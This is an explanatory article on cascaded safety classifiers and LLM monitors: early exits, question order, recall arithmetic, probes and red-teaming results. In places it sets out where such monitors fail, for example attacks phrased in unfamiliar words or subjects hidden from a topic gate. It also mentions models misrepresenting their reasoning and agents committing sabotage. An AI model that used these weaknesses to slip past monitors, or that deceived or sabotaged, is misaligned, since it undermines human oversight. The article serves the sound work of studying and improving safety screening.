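# Order effects and early termination in sequential safety classification

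## How a sequential safety classifier reaches a verdict

A safety classifier is a program that reads what people send to an AI system, or what the system sends back, and labels it as harmful or harmless. Some classifiers use finer categories. Companies that run chatbots use them to block dangerous answers, and researchers use them to count how often a model misbehaves. The text is usually a transcript, which is a record of a conversation or of the steps an AI agent took while using software tools to do a task. Some classifiers are small models trained on labeled examples. Others are LLM judges, which are large language models (LLMs) prompted to label or score text, here for safety.

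Many safety classification systems are sequential pipelines, which apply a set of classifiers or questions to the same transcript one after another and often stop before the end of the set. A pipeline makes an early exit when it assigns a final label before the last stage, and it escalates when it passes the transcript to the next stage without a final label. Harmful behavior is rare in most traffic, so nearly every transcript is labeled harmless, and most get that label early. A transcript that contains something harmful can also get this label, either because the pipeline answers an early question wrongly or because a correct answer ends the process before the pipeline reaches the relevant question.

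*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes GuardChain, a pipeline with three stages: a filter that matches fixed text patterns, a light classifier that runs on a CPU, and a larger model that needs a GPU. Each stage returns "block", "allow" or "escalate". A "block" or "allow" from either of the first two stages ends the process early, so the large model receives only the prompts that the light classifier could not settle with confidence. The confidence threshold is adjustable, and narrowing the range of scores treated as uncertain reduces the large model's work but lets more harmful prompts through.

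A single model can carry out all the steps. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests how safely chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal, and its judge is one LLM that works through a flow chart. The judge reads a whole conversation and then answers up to 35 questions one at a time, most of them yes or no, with each answer determining the next question. The questions fall under five headings, such as whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk and whether it guided the user to human help, and under each heading they run from the most severe failure to the least. A "yes" generally means that the chatbot failed in that way. That answer sets the rating for the heading, and the judge skips the remaining questions there. The best rating requires a "no" to every question under the heading. If the judge finds no suicide risk in the conversation, it marks the headings as not relevant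 and stops.

The consequences of stopping early vary greatly across that flow chart. After a correct "yes" to a severe failure, the skipped questions could only have found equally severe or milder failures, so the rating stands and only detail is lost. Belli and colleagues openly accept that loss because they want the rating, not a full list of failures. But if the classifier wrongly answers "no risk", it stops without checking how the chatbot treated a user in danger.

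### Why cost leads to stages

The best safety classifiers tend to use a lot of compute. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a classifier that reasons through a written policy before giving a verdict, and notes that it "can be time and compute-intensive". Internally, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that a similar reasoning model then reviews. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some of its launches. At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, an earlier set of classifiers against misuse raised computing costs by 23%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives this increase as one reason the system was hard to deploy.

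The usual remedy is a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute reads everything and passes only some items to one that needs more. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so that stage can tolerate more false alarms and use a weaker model.

### Three meanings of "order"

People who discuss these systems use "order" for three different things:

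- The order of stages is the sequence in which separate classifiers handle a transcript: in the monitor that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes, a fast topic classifier comes before a slower safety reasoner.
- The order of questions in one context is the sequence in which a single model answers several questions about the same text: the WildGuard classifier's prompt, which *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (2025) reprints, asks whether the request is harmful, then whether the response is a refusal, then whether the response is harmful.
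- The order of answer options is the sequence in which one prompt lists the permitted verdicts: the template in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), for a safety classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team, offers Safe, Unsafe and Controversial.

The order of stages, questions and answer options can change a verdict in different ways. Suppose two stages each judge a transcript without knowing the other's result, and the pipeline flags only what both flag. Swapping those stages changes only the cost of running the pipeline, not the final set of flags. The order of questions in one context can affect the verdict because a language model generates its answers from left to right, so later answers depend on earlier ones. The order of answer options is logically irrelevant to the task. If reordering them changes the verdict, that is position bias, a change in the verdict caused by where an option,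 criterion or item appears in the prompt.

A stopping rule gives the order of questions still more force, because it also settles which label wins when two would fit. Kim, Li and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Ask*, print a judge prompt of this kind in full. It is not a safety prompt and serves here only to illustrate the form. Kim and colleagues trained small language models to put questions to a larger advisor model, which sees the question and nothing else, and they wanted to know what sort of questions the small models were sending. Their judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, receives the original problem together with the question. The prompt tells it to apply the checks "IN ORDER and stopping at the first that decides". In paraphrase, they are:

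1. If the question leans on context it does not give, or leaves out a value needed to answer it, reply INCOMPLETE.
2. If it asks for anything other than exactly what the original problem asks, such as an intermediate result, reply TRANSFORM.
3. If it states something that the original problem does not, such as a hint or a derived value, reply HINT. If it adds nothing, reply FULL_TASK.

The judge must reply with a single word, and the order of its checks can change which word it gives, as one of the paper's examples shows. In the original problem, Theo buys a pen for $2 and a piece of paper for $1 less than three times the price of the pen, and the solver must work out his change from $10. The small model asked the advisor, "What is the cost of the pen?" Kim and colleagues class this question as incomplete, since the advisor has no way to know the price. But the question also qualifies as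 TRANSFORM, which requires only that it ask for something other than the change. If the first two checks were swapped, the label would change to TRANSFORM, even though the answer to each check would stay the same.

Putting INCOMPLETE first makes sense in a study meant mainly to catch unanswerable questions, but it can lower the other totals. The TRANSFORM total, for example, leaves out questions that transform the problem but were already labeled INCOMPLETE. Judges in safety research sometimes work the same way. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) includes a prompt that sorts model responses using a six-step decision tree with plain compliance at the bottom. This is an example of first-match labeling, in which an item takes the label of the first question in a list that gets a "yes".

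### A million invented transcripts

To see what a pipeline gets right and wrong, it helps to follow some numbers through one. The following example is invented. A company has 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful. The share of all items that are truly harmful is the base rate, here 0.01%, or one in 10,000. Real categories can be this rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. (Those are signs of distress in users, not harmful acts by a model, but the counting problem is the same.)

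The company runs a two-stage cascade. Recall is the share of harmful transcripts that a classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts it flags. Stage one uses little compute and has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. Stage two uses much more compute and has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% on the transcripts that reach it. The example also assumes that the two stages' errors are independent, so whether stage one classifies a transcript correctly has no bearing on whether stage two would.

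| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 100 | 999,900 |
| Early exit at stage one, labeled harmless | 5 | 949,905 |
| Escalated to stage two | 95 | 49,995 |
| Labeled harmless at stage two | 9.5 | about 49,495 |
| Flagged at the end | 85.5 | about 500 |

The half transcripts appear because the counts are averages over many such batches. Recall for the whole pipeline is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. This is lower than the recall of either stage because both stages must flag a harmful transcript, and a miss at stage one is final. Each further stage of this kind lowers recall again, so a third stage with 90% recall would bring it down to about 77%. False positive rates also multiply, which reduces false alarms. The combined rate is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%, which is about 500 false alarms in nearly a million harmless transcripts.

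Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. Here it is 85.5 out of roughly 585, or about 15%, so a person who reads the flagged transcripts finds a harmful one about every seventh time. That looks poor for a pipeline that wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 2,000, and the base rate is the reason. With b for the base rate, r for the pipeline's recall and f for its false positive rate,

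precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

When b is tiny, even a very small f produces more false alarms than there are harmful items to find. OpenAI compares this to medical testing, where a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may still flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the same two classifiers run on a collection in which one transcript in 100 is harmful, precision rises to about 95%. Precision measured on a test set rich in harmful examples is therefore a poor guide to precision on live traffic.

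Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is misleading at this base rate because it ranks a program that labels everything harmless above the cascade. That program catches nothing harmful, yet it makes only 100 errors in a million labels. The cascade makes about 515, nearly all of them false alarms.

The cascade saves money. Suppose stage two costs 20 times as much per transcript as stage one. In the cascade, stage two reads only 50,090 transcripts, about 5% of the total, so the whole run costs about a tenth as much as sending everything to stage two. Running stage two alone would catch 90 harmful transcripts instead of 85.5, but it would raise 9,999 false alarms instead of 500. Putting stage two first would still catch 85.5 harmful transcripts and raise 500 false alarms, but it would cost about ten times as much as the original order.

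These results depend on the independence assumption, which is convenient but probably false for most real pairs of classifiers. If one model misclassifies a transcript, another may well do the same. The five harmful transcripts that exit at stage one are very hard to find again because they are among 949,910 with the same label, about one in 190,000.

Supporters of staged screening argue that a first stage that uses little compute and allows early exit makes it practical to check all traffic, and that a generous first threshold keeps the number of missed harms small. Critics of early stopping want a separate answer to every question on every transcript, so that an earlier answer or a common label doesn't cause a rare harm to be missed. A third position is that the judge should be able to give a score, or answer "uncertain" and send the case for review, because a forced yes or no leaves out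 how uncertain the judgment is. Most of the relevant experiments test one classifier or one prompt at a time, so applying their results to a whole pipeline takes an extra step of inference, much like the multiplication in the invented example.

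## The case for cheap screening with early exit

The argument for a cascade assumes a fixed budget. In the invented example of a million transcripts, the cascade cost about a tenth as much as running the costly classifier on everything. For the same money, the company could run the costly classifier alone on a random tenth of its traffic, but it would catch only about 9 of the 100 harmful transcripts, compared with 85.5 for the cascade. Supporters can therefore accept that stage one permanently loses five harmful transcripts, since the alternative at that price would miss about 91.

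A false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check, so the company can also set the first threshold low and raise recall. A classifier that refuses everything it flags needs a high threshold to keep wrongful refusals rare, so it will miss harm that looks only mildly suspicious.

The arithmetic behind this argument is sound, but in practice it depends on the first stage's recall, which a company can tune only on harmful examples that somebody has already collected.

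### Anthropic's two cascades

Cunningham and colleagues built two cascades at Anthropic and compared them with two systems that had no escalation. All four guard Claude models against people who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The oldest, the "last generation", has one classifier for the user's message and another for the model's answer. The next has a single exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It resisted attacks better but used 50% more compute, so the team turned to cascades to reduce compute use.

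In the first cascade, a small exchange classifier screens all traffic and escalates about 10% of it to a classifier that uses about three times as much compute. The first threshold was set so that the small classifier flagged the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal collections, and the second threshold keeps refusals rare. This system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but much of the saving came from updating the second-stage classifier, which alone reduced compute threefold. The cascade contributed the remaining factor of about 1.8. The small classifier accounts for about 77% of the system's compute because it screens all the traffic.

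The production system replaces that small classifier with a linear probe. When a language model writes an answer, each token (a word or part of a word) passes through many layers, and every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability of harm:

p(harm) = σ(w · a + b).

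Here a is the list of activations, w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The sum inside the brackets is the logit. The guarded model already computes its activations, so the probe adds only one weighted sum per token. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues put this at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

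The probe scores the answer while the model is still writing it, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two conversations share a harmless opening and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 50% on that opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put most of the training weight on the stretches where the probe is most confident of harm. The probe can then score an opening as harmless without penalty and still flag what follows, so a "harmless" verdict is provisional until the answer ends. They also averaged the logits over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not trigger a flag.

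When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

This differs from the invented cascade, in which both stages had to flag a transcript. With made-up logits of −1 from the probe (a 27% probability of harm) and 3 from the classifier (95%), the final logit is 0.8, or 69%. A high classifier score can therefore outweigh a low probe score, but only if the exchange first passes the probe's threshold.

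| System | Classifier compute (last generation = 100) | Share of production traffic refused | Serious failures in red-teaming | Failures per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

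The compute and refusal figures strongly support screening with a probe and exiting early. Anthropic ran the production system in shadow mode on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic through December 2025, recording verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, all of which would have been refused if the probe had made the final decision. The whole system flagged 0.05%, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges. False alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic, since that figure includes any justified refusals. The production system refuses slightly more than the two-stage cascade but uses an eighth of the compute.

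### Eight serious failures in 993,000 attempts

The robustness figures are weaker evidence. They come from red-teaming, in which Anthropic paid outsiders to attack each system. The testers tried to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight weapons questions they were given. An answer counted if it met at least half as many grading points as an answer from an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

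They report the production system as the most robust of the four, but its failure rate is based on a single failure in 198,000 attempts. A second failure would have raised the rate to 0.0101 per thousand, the highest among the three newer systems. If the system's true rate were the same as the two-stage cascade's, that many attempts would produce one failure or none nearly half the time. Even at the last generation's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, but testers refine one idea over many attempts, so the real uncertainty is larger.

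Pooling the three newer systems helps a little. Together they had 8 serious failures in 993,000 attempts, less than half the previous generation's rate. But all three judge the answer in context, and only two have stages, so the comparison supports exchange classifiers over the older design but provides little evidence about cascades.

The case for cascades requires only evidence that staging did no great damage, not a ranking. The figures are compatible with that, but also with a production failure rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand (the top of a 95% confidence interval), three times the rate observed for the single exchange classifier.

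The conditions also changed between campaigns. Before testing the cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with grading rubrics, and raised the top reward to $35,000 while cutting rewards for less general attacks. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the production system. No tester in the bounty program found an attack on the two-stage cascade that worked on all eight questions, but expert testers outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

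A more basic problem with using these results as evidence about early exit is that red-teaming measures how hard it is for a determined person to get past the system on a known subject, while recall also depends on kinds of harm that no tester thought to try. An attack that drew detailed answers to only five of the eight questions would not have counted as a serious failure, and neither would a single dangerous answer to an ordinary user. This is not a flaw in Anthropic's system, which was built for weapons questions. But a company that copied the design to detect, say, agents that hide their mistakes would need new measurements of the probe's recall on that behavior.

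### Google's cascade with two exits

In Anthropic's production system an exchange can leave early only as harmless. A cascade can also have an early exit at the other end. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested one that looks for requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe reads the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, as it processes the user's prompt. Two thresholds then divide the scores:

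- At or below the lower threshold, the cascade labels the prompt harmless and stops.
- At or above the upper threshold, it labels the prompt harmful and stops.
- Between the two, a language model reads the prompt and decides.

Both exits save calls to the language model, but a false alarm scoring above the upper threshold gets no second check. The argument for a tolerant first stage therefore applies only to the middle band.

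Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds by starting with a cascade that sends every prompt to the language model, then reassigning prompts to the probe from the two ends of its score range. Each reassigned prompt saves a call and changes the total error by the difference between the probe's error and the language model's on that prompt. The method always makes the reassignment that adds the least error per call saved. Some reassignments lower the total error because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that the language model gets wrong.

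The best cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested had a lower weighted error than either of its parts, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. Flash alone scored 2.04%, and their selected probe scored 2.64% at less than a ten-thousandth of Flash's cost. The confidence intervals are wide and most of them overlap, so the safer reading is that the cascade did about as well as Flash for far less money. Kramár and colleagues give the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

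An error of about 2% also sounds better than it is. In the weighted measure, a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a percentage point of missed attacks. The rates behind it look quite different:

| | Flash alone | Selected probe alone |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% |
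| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Missed attacks from automated red-teaming | 20.7% | 42.5% |

The weighting is less lopsided than it seems. In the invented million transcripts, one percentage point of false alarms is 9,999 transcripts, while one point of misses is a single transcript. Even if the false-alarm rate counted ten times as much as the miss rate, each missed harm would be treated as being as bad as about 1,000 false alarms. But the choice of weighting greatly affects recall. With an earlier weighting that gave misses a fifth of their present weight, the same probe design missed 69.6% of the automated red-teaming attacks instead of 42.5%, and its false-alarm rate on ordinary short prompts was 0.2% instead of 0.7%. Each company therefore has to choose whether to tune for recall, and can quietly reverse that choice.

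Kramár and colleagues also found that a first stage can fail badly on a kind of input it has not seen. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that were mostly computer code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A simple linear probe, which averages its score over the whole prompt, missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in long prompts, because a few harmful lines barely change an average over so much harmless text. Their selected probe instead uses the highest average over any ten neighboring tokens, which cut its misses to 3%. This design solved the problem, but only because somebody had thought to test long prompts. The work has since informed the misuse probes that Google runs on Gemini.

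### OpenAI's topic gate

The first stage can also have an easier task than the second. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a monitor for biological threats in which a fast classifier checks only whether content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model places the content in a taxonomy that runs from general scientific explanation to help with weapons, and this category determines whether the user may see it. The monitor covers all traffic to the GPT-5 reasoning models in ChatGPT and screens user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.

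Screening for topic first is sensible because topic is easier to judge than danger. To decide whether a question about a virus is dangerous, a classifier has to weigh the detail requested and how someone could use it, while recognizing that the question concerns biology takes much less information. A weak harm classifier may judge a polite question with a plausible research purpose to be harmless, but a topic classifier would still send it to the reasoning model because it is about biology. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this approach with their own first stage, which looks for attempts to get around the safeguards.

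OpenAI gives recall and precision for each tier:

| | Question | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Is this about biology? | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor, on deliberately hard cases | Is this dangerous biology? | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The product of the two recalls, 80%, is a poor estimate of how much dangerous content the monitor catches. The hard cases for the second tier include attacks that an earlier version of the monitor missed, so recall on typical dangerous content is probably higher. The 96% is the share of all biology conversations that the classifier recognizes, not the share of dangerous ones. The missing 4% may be mostly chats that touch on biology in passing, in which case the gate loses almost no dangerous content. But if they include conversations where someone deliberately hid the subject, the gate could lose much more than 4% of the dangerous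 content. The published figures aren't enough to tell which is true.

The test results are also getting old, since they come from ChatGPT agent, an earlier product whose monitoring models OpenAI reused for GPT-5 without further testing. OpenAI has kept the design, however. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) applies the GPT-5 safeguards to biological and chemical risk, and the later GPT-6 Astra card describes a monitor with the same two tiers.

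Content that the first tier of OpenAI's monitor labels "not biology" never reaches the second, so one mistake gets it past both. OpenAI describes the arrangement as defense in depth, in which harmful content would have to get past every layer, but this overstates the protection these two tiers provide. The repeated checks give some protection because the topic classifier can still flag an exchange if the request hides its subject but the answer is openly about biology. OpenAI also scans conversations separately to find accounts to ban.

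A topic gate works best when the harm is tied to a subject, as with biological weapons, but some harms can occur in conversations about anything. OpenAI reports that a separate monitor flagged deception in about 2.1% of responses from GPT-5's main reasoning model, in a set of conversations chosen to be representative. Deception here means that the response misrepresents the model's reasoning or what it has done. A model can do this while fixing code or planning a holiday, and no list of topics would pick those conversations out. A biology gate would correctly label such a transcript "not biology" and end the screening, even though the transcript contained harm. For rare misbehavior by AI agents, whose work is mostly ordinary coding and office tasks, this seems a more serious limit than the missing 4%.

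### How wide to make the uncertain band

Whatever the first stage asks, someone has to decide how much to escalate. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, gives a simple formula for what this costs. The paper presents a small security model with two modes: a fast one that returns a probability without writing anything, and a slow one that writes out an answer. If p is the share of cases that go to the slow mode, then

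cost of cascade / cost of slow mode alone = p + (cost of fast mode / cost of slow mode).

For the invented cascade, this gives 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, as before. The formula also explains why Anthropic switched to a probe. If the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second, the ratio cannot fall below 0.33 however little the system escalates, whereas a probe uses so little compute that the ratio is close to the escalated share.

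Widening the band should make the early exits more reliable, and it did in one of Mayoral-Vilches's tests. The task was to tell whether a model's response was a refusal, which is easier than judging harm. On 600 responses, the fast mode alone was right 94.8% of the time. When it deferred the cases it scored between 0.3 and 0.7, it decided 85% of the cases and got 99.6% of those right. With a band from 0.1 to 0.9, it decided 60% and got all of them right.

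Overall accuracy also depends on the cases that don't exit early, and escalating them helps only if the second stage classifies them more accurately than the first would. In a related test of the same task, the fast mode scored 96.5% and the slow mode only about 77%. The cascade scored 82.3%, well below the fast mode alone.

A test closer to safety screening used 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection:

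| Setup | Sent to slow mode | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode, threshold 0.3 | none | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| Fast mode, threshold 0.2 | none | 95.5% | 16.2% |
| Cascade, band from 0.3 to 0.7 | about 34% | 94.4% | 14.8% |
| Slow mode alone | all | 96.6% | 14.3% |

Compared with the slow mode alone, the cascade loses about two points of recall and saves two thirds of the slow calls. But the fast mode alone, with its threshold lowered to 0.2, would have had slightly better recall and nearly as few false alarms as the cascade, without any slow calls. The cascade flags any score above 0.2 unless the slow mode clears the request, and the slow mode sees only scores from 0.3 to 0.7. Its roughly 750 slow calls therefore cleared about 3 harmless requests and about 22 harmful ones. With only 210 harmless requests, the false positive rates are rough, but a company should make this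 comparison before adding a second stage.

The trade-off was different on records of AI agents at work. The cascade sent 9% of 236 records to the slow mode and caught 103 of the 125 risky ones, while the slow mode alone caught 91. But the cascade also flagged 35 of the 111 safe records, compared with 20 for the slow mode alone.

Escalating only the prompts with uncertain scores does not correct the first stage's confident errors. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* tests GuardChain on attacks from five sources that were not in the light classifier's training data. That classifier relies on word and character patterns, so it tends to score attacks in unfamiliar words as harmless. It labeled 2,307 of the 3,196 unfamiliar attacks (72%) harmless. GuardChain escalates any prompt whose score is within 0.15 of the midpoint, which here was a fifth of all prompts, and the larger model recovered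 397 of the missed attacks. About 60% of the attacks still got through, whereas the larger model caught 97.5% when it was run on every prompt.

Widening the band from 0.05 to 0.15 on either side of the midpoint raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 0.478 to 0.573 on these attacks. On familiar attacks, the same change raised F1 only from 0.911 to 0.912, so a company that tested its pipeline on familiar attacks alone would see no reason to widen the band. The effect of a given width also depends on the task. The 0.15 margin sent about 2% of prompts to the larger model in the test on familiar attacks and 99.5% in a test on toxic language, where the light classifier's best threshold was far from the midpoint.

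In the test on unfamiliar attacks, the pipeline made a modest saving, costing about $3.58 per million requests against $6.80 for the larger model alone. To catch the attacks it missed, the pipeline would have to escalate prompts that the light classifier scores as clearly harmless. Nearly every prompt in live traffic scores that way, so escalating them all would use up the saving that justified the cascade.

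## The case for asking every question separately

Stage two of a cascade can correct stage one's false alarms but not its misses, because it only receives the transcripts that stage one flags. In the invented cascade, stage one clears five of the 100 harmful transcripts, so recall couldn't exceed 95% even if the company replaced stage two with a perfect classifier.

Critics of early stopping would therefore have the model answer every question about every transcript, each in a separate call, and combine the answers only at the end. A "yes" to one question then never stops another from being asked. The benefit depends on how the pipeline uses the answers, and for some pipelines separate calls only increase the cost.

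### When the order of questions matters

When a pipeline flags only what every stage flags, and each stage's answer is fixed, order affects only the cost. Asking the remaining questions after an early exit wouldn't change the flags either, since a single "no" already settles the matter. If stage one costs c₁ per transcript and escalates a share p₁ of what it reads, and c₂ and p₂ are the same quantities for stage two, then

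cost with stage one first = c₁ + p₁ × c₂

cost with stage two first = c₂ + p₂ × c₁.

In the invented cascade, the stages cost 1 and 20 units per transcript and pass on about 5% and 1% of transcripts, so the first order costs about 2 units per transcript and the second about 20. Rearranging the formulas shows that the stage with the smaller c / (1 − p), its cost per transcript dismissed, should go first.

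Order affects the labels when two stages can end the process with different labels, as in first-match labeling. Another invented example has a million transcripts of AI agents at work. In 50,000 of them, the agent makes an ordinary mistake. In 100, it commits sabotage, meaning that it deliberately damages the work, and 60 of those 100 also contain a separate ordinary mistake. A judge that never errs has two questions to answer.

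| Design | Labeled "sabotage" | Labeled "ordinary mistake" |
|---|---|---|
| First match, "ordinary mistake?" first | 40 | 50,000 |
| First match, "sabotage?" first | 100 | 49,940 |
| Both questions on every transcript | 100 | 50,000 |

The first design misses 60 cases of sabotage even though every answer is correct. A better judge would miss them too, because the process ends before the second question. Swapping the questions recovers all 60 and lowers the count of ordinary mistakes by only about 0.1%, so anyone who must use first-match labeling should list the rare and serious labels first.

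That repair can add false positives when the judge makes errors. The judge now answers the sabotage question for all million transcripts, and with a false positive rate of 1% it would mislabel about 10,000 innocent ones as sabotage. About 500 of those would be ordinary mistakes that lose their correct label.

Labels overlap in real data too, although the 60% figure is invented. For *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (Pérez, Luque and colleagues, 2022), annotators labeled 56,869 replies to Argentine news outlets on Twitter. An annotator who found a comment hateful marked every protected characteristic it attacked, from a list of eight. The 8,715 comments that a majority found hateful have 10,895 of these marks in total. First-match labeling keeps at most one mark per comment, so it would have discarded at least 2,180 of them, or a fifth. Attacks on women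 and attacks on appearance occurred together most often, so a list with appearance near the top would have undercounted attacks on women.

The same project also used an early exit that did not affect the main label. Two annotators read each comment, and a third read it only if at least one of them had marked it as hateful. A comment needed two votes out of three to be labeled hateful, so after two "no" votes, a third vote could not have changed the result. Critics have no reason to object to this kind of exit.

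Other designs make labels exclusive from the start. *LLM-as-classifier* (You, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a prompt in which a language model picks one of several mutually exclusive parent classes and then chooses only among that parent's child classes. A document that belongs under two parents can be assigned only one, and if the model picks the wrong parent, it can no longer choose the right child. The paper, written entirely by Google employees, reports no accuracy results for the method, so it is unknown how often either problem would occur.

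The discussion so far treats the answers as fixed. But when one model answers several questions in one context, changing their order may also change its answers. Asking each question in a separate call removes that possibility.

### Errors along a path

Separate calls don't remove the other problem with long sequences, which is that errors compound. If a harmful transcript has to get the right answer to five questions in a row, and each question has a recall of 95%, then with independent errors the share that survives is

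0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 77%.

If each question has 95% recall and the questions fail independently, a path of ten questions keeps about 60% of the transcripts it should keep. To keep 95% over five questions, each one would need a recall of about 99%. These figures depend on the independence assumption. At 95% recall per question, a five-question path keeps 95% if all the questions fail on the same transcripts, and 75% if no two fail on the same transcript.

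*SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) allows a rough check of this arithmetic. It turns written rules into trees of questions that a judge model answers one by one, with each answer determining the next branch. One tree sorts bank customers' queries into 77 types of request. It needed an average of 7.69 questions per query, and the judge answered about 6.2% of them wrongly. If errors were independent and any single error sent a query to the wrong type, about 61% of queries would have reached the right one. The actual figure was 82%. After Gao and colleagues reworded some questions and trained the judge on corrected answers, the same calculation gives about 77%, and the actual figure was 86%.

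So multiplication overstates the effect of wrong answers here, either because they cluster on the same queries or because some of them don't change the final decision. But 542 of the first tree's 553 wrong decisions still had at least one wrong answer along the path.

Asking every question separately changes this calculation only if the pipeline also stops requiring a chain of correct answers. If the pipeline asks "sabotage?" about every transcript and flags any that gets a "yes", catching a case of sabotage takes one correct answer instead of five. If the company asks the five questions separately but then follows the same path through the answers, recall stays at 77%.

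### Blocking

Researchers who sort documents into trees of topics ran into the same problem more than twenty years ago. In the usual top-down method, nicknamed the "pachinko machine" after the Japanese game, a classifier at the root decides whether a document belongs in the tree, and later classifiers choose narrower and narrower branches until they reach a specific topic. Armano (2016), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Progressive Filtering*, explains that such a system has to make several correct decisions in a row and usually can't recover from errors near the top.

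Lim, Sun and Ng (2003), in *Performance measurement framework for hierarchical text classification*, gave the failure a measure. A document is blocked when a classifier higher in the tree wrongly rejects it, so that the classifier for its true topic never sees it. The blocking factor of a classifier is

documents it wrongly rejects / all documents that belong somewhere beneath it.

A document with two topics counts twice. The experiments tested support vector machines and naive Bayes classifiers on three small topic trees built from Reuters news articles. Support vector machines look for the boundary that separates two groups of examples by the widest margin. Naive Bayes is an older method that treats each word as separate evidence.

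| Classifier acting as a gate | Test labels beneath it | Blocked, support vector machine | Blocked, naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of the oil and grain tree | 584 | 4.3% | 10.1% |
| Root of the livestock and vegetable oil tree | 142 | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Root of the animal feed and metals tree | 130 | 10.8% | 15.4% |
| Livestock branch | 48 | 18.7% | 31.3% |

The livestock figures rest on 9 and 15 blocked labels, and Lim and colleagues attribute the figures to a shortage of examples. Examples of rare harms are normally scarce too. A blocking factor that looks small can also account for much of what a system misses. In the oil and grain tree, the support vector machines missed 53 labels, and the root caused 25 of those misses, including all seven missed articles about crude oil. Better specialist classifiers further down could not have recovered any of the 25.

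These are old classifiers sorting tidy news articles, so the percentages shouldn't carry over to safety screening, but the structure does. The root serves much the same function as OpenAI's biology gate.

Letting the process stop partway down doesn't solve the problem. *A Route Confidence Evaluation Method for Reliable Hierarchical Text Categorization* (2012) points out that a system that may stop at a general topic can also stop there because a classifier wrongly rejected the document. In the output, this error looks the same as a correct decision that no narrower topic applied.

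Lim and colleagues concluded in 2003 that either the upper classifiers need careful design to avoid blocking, or the lower ones should re-examine what the upper ones reject. The second option is close to what critics of early stopping want today. *Blocking reduction strategies in hierarchical text classification* (Lim, Sun and colleagues, 2004) tested three remedies on the Reuters articles: lowering the upper thresholds, combining scores from different levels, and "restricted voting", which changes the tree so that a blocked document gets another chance. All three reduced blocking and improved accuracy, and restricted voting did best.

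Shen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Three-way decisions based blocking reduction models in hierarchical classification*, are more dismissive of remedies that only adjust scores, which they think help little. They are recommending their own structural method, and the 2004 experiments did find some benefit from adjusting scores, but both groups favor changing the tree. Shen and colleagues used photographs of clothes and dogs, and first counted how often items from each narrow category ended up under each wrong parent. Where this was common, they added the category under the wrong parent as well. In borderline cases, the system compares the photograph with the average of each category. If the photograph is closer to a category under another parent, the system checks it again with that parent's classifier.

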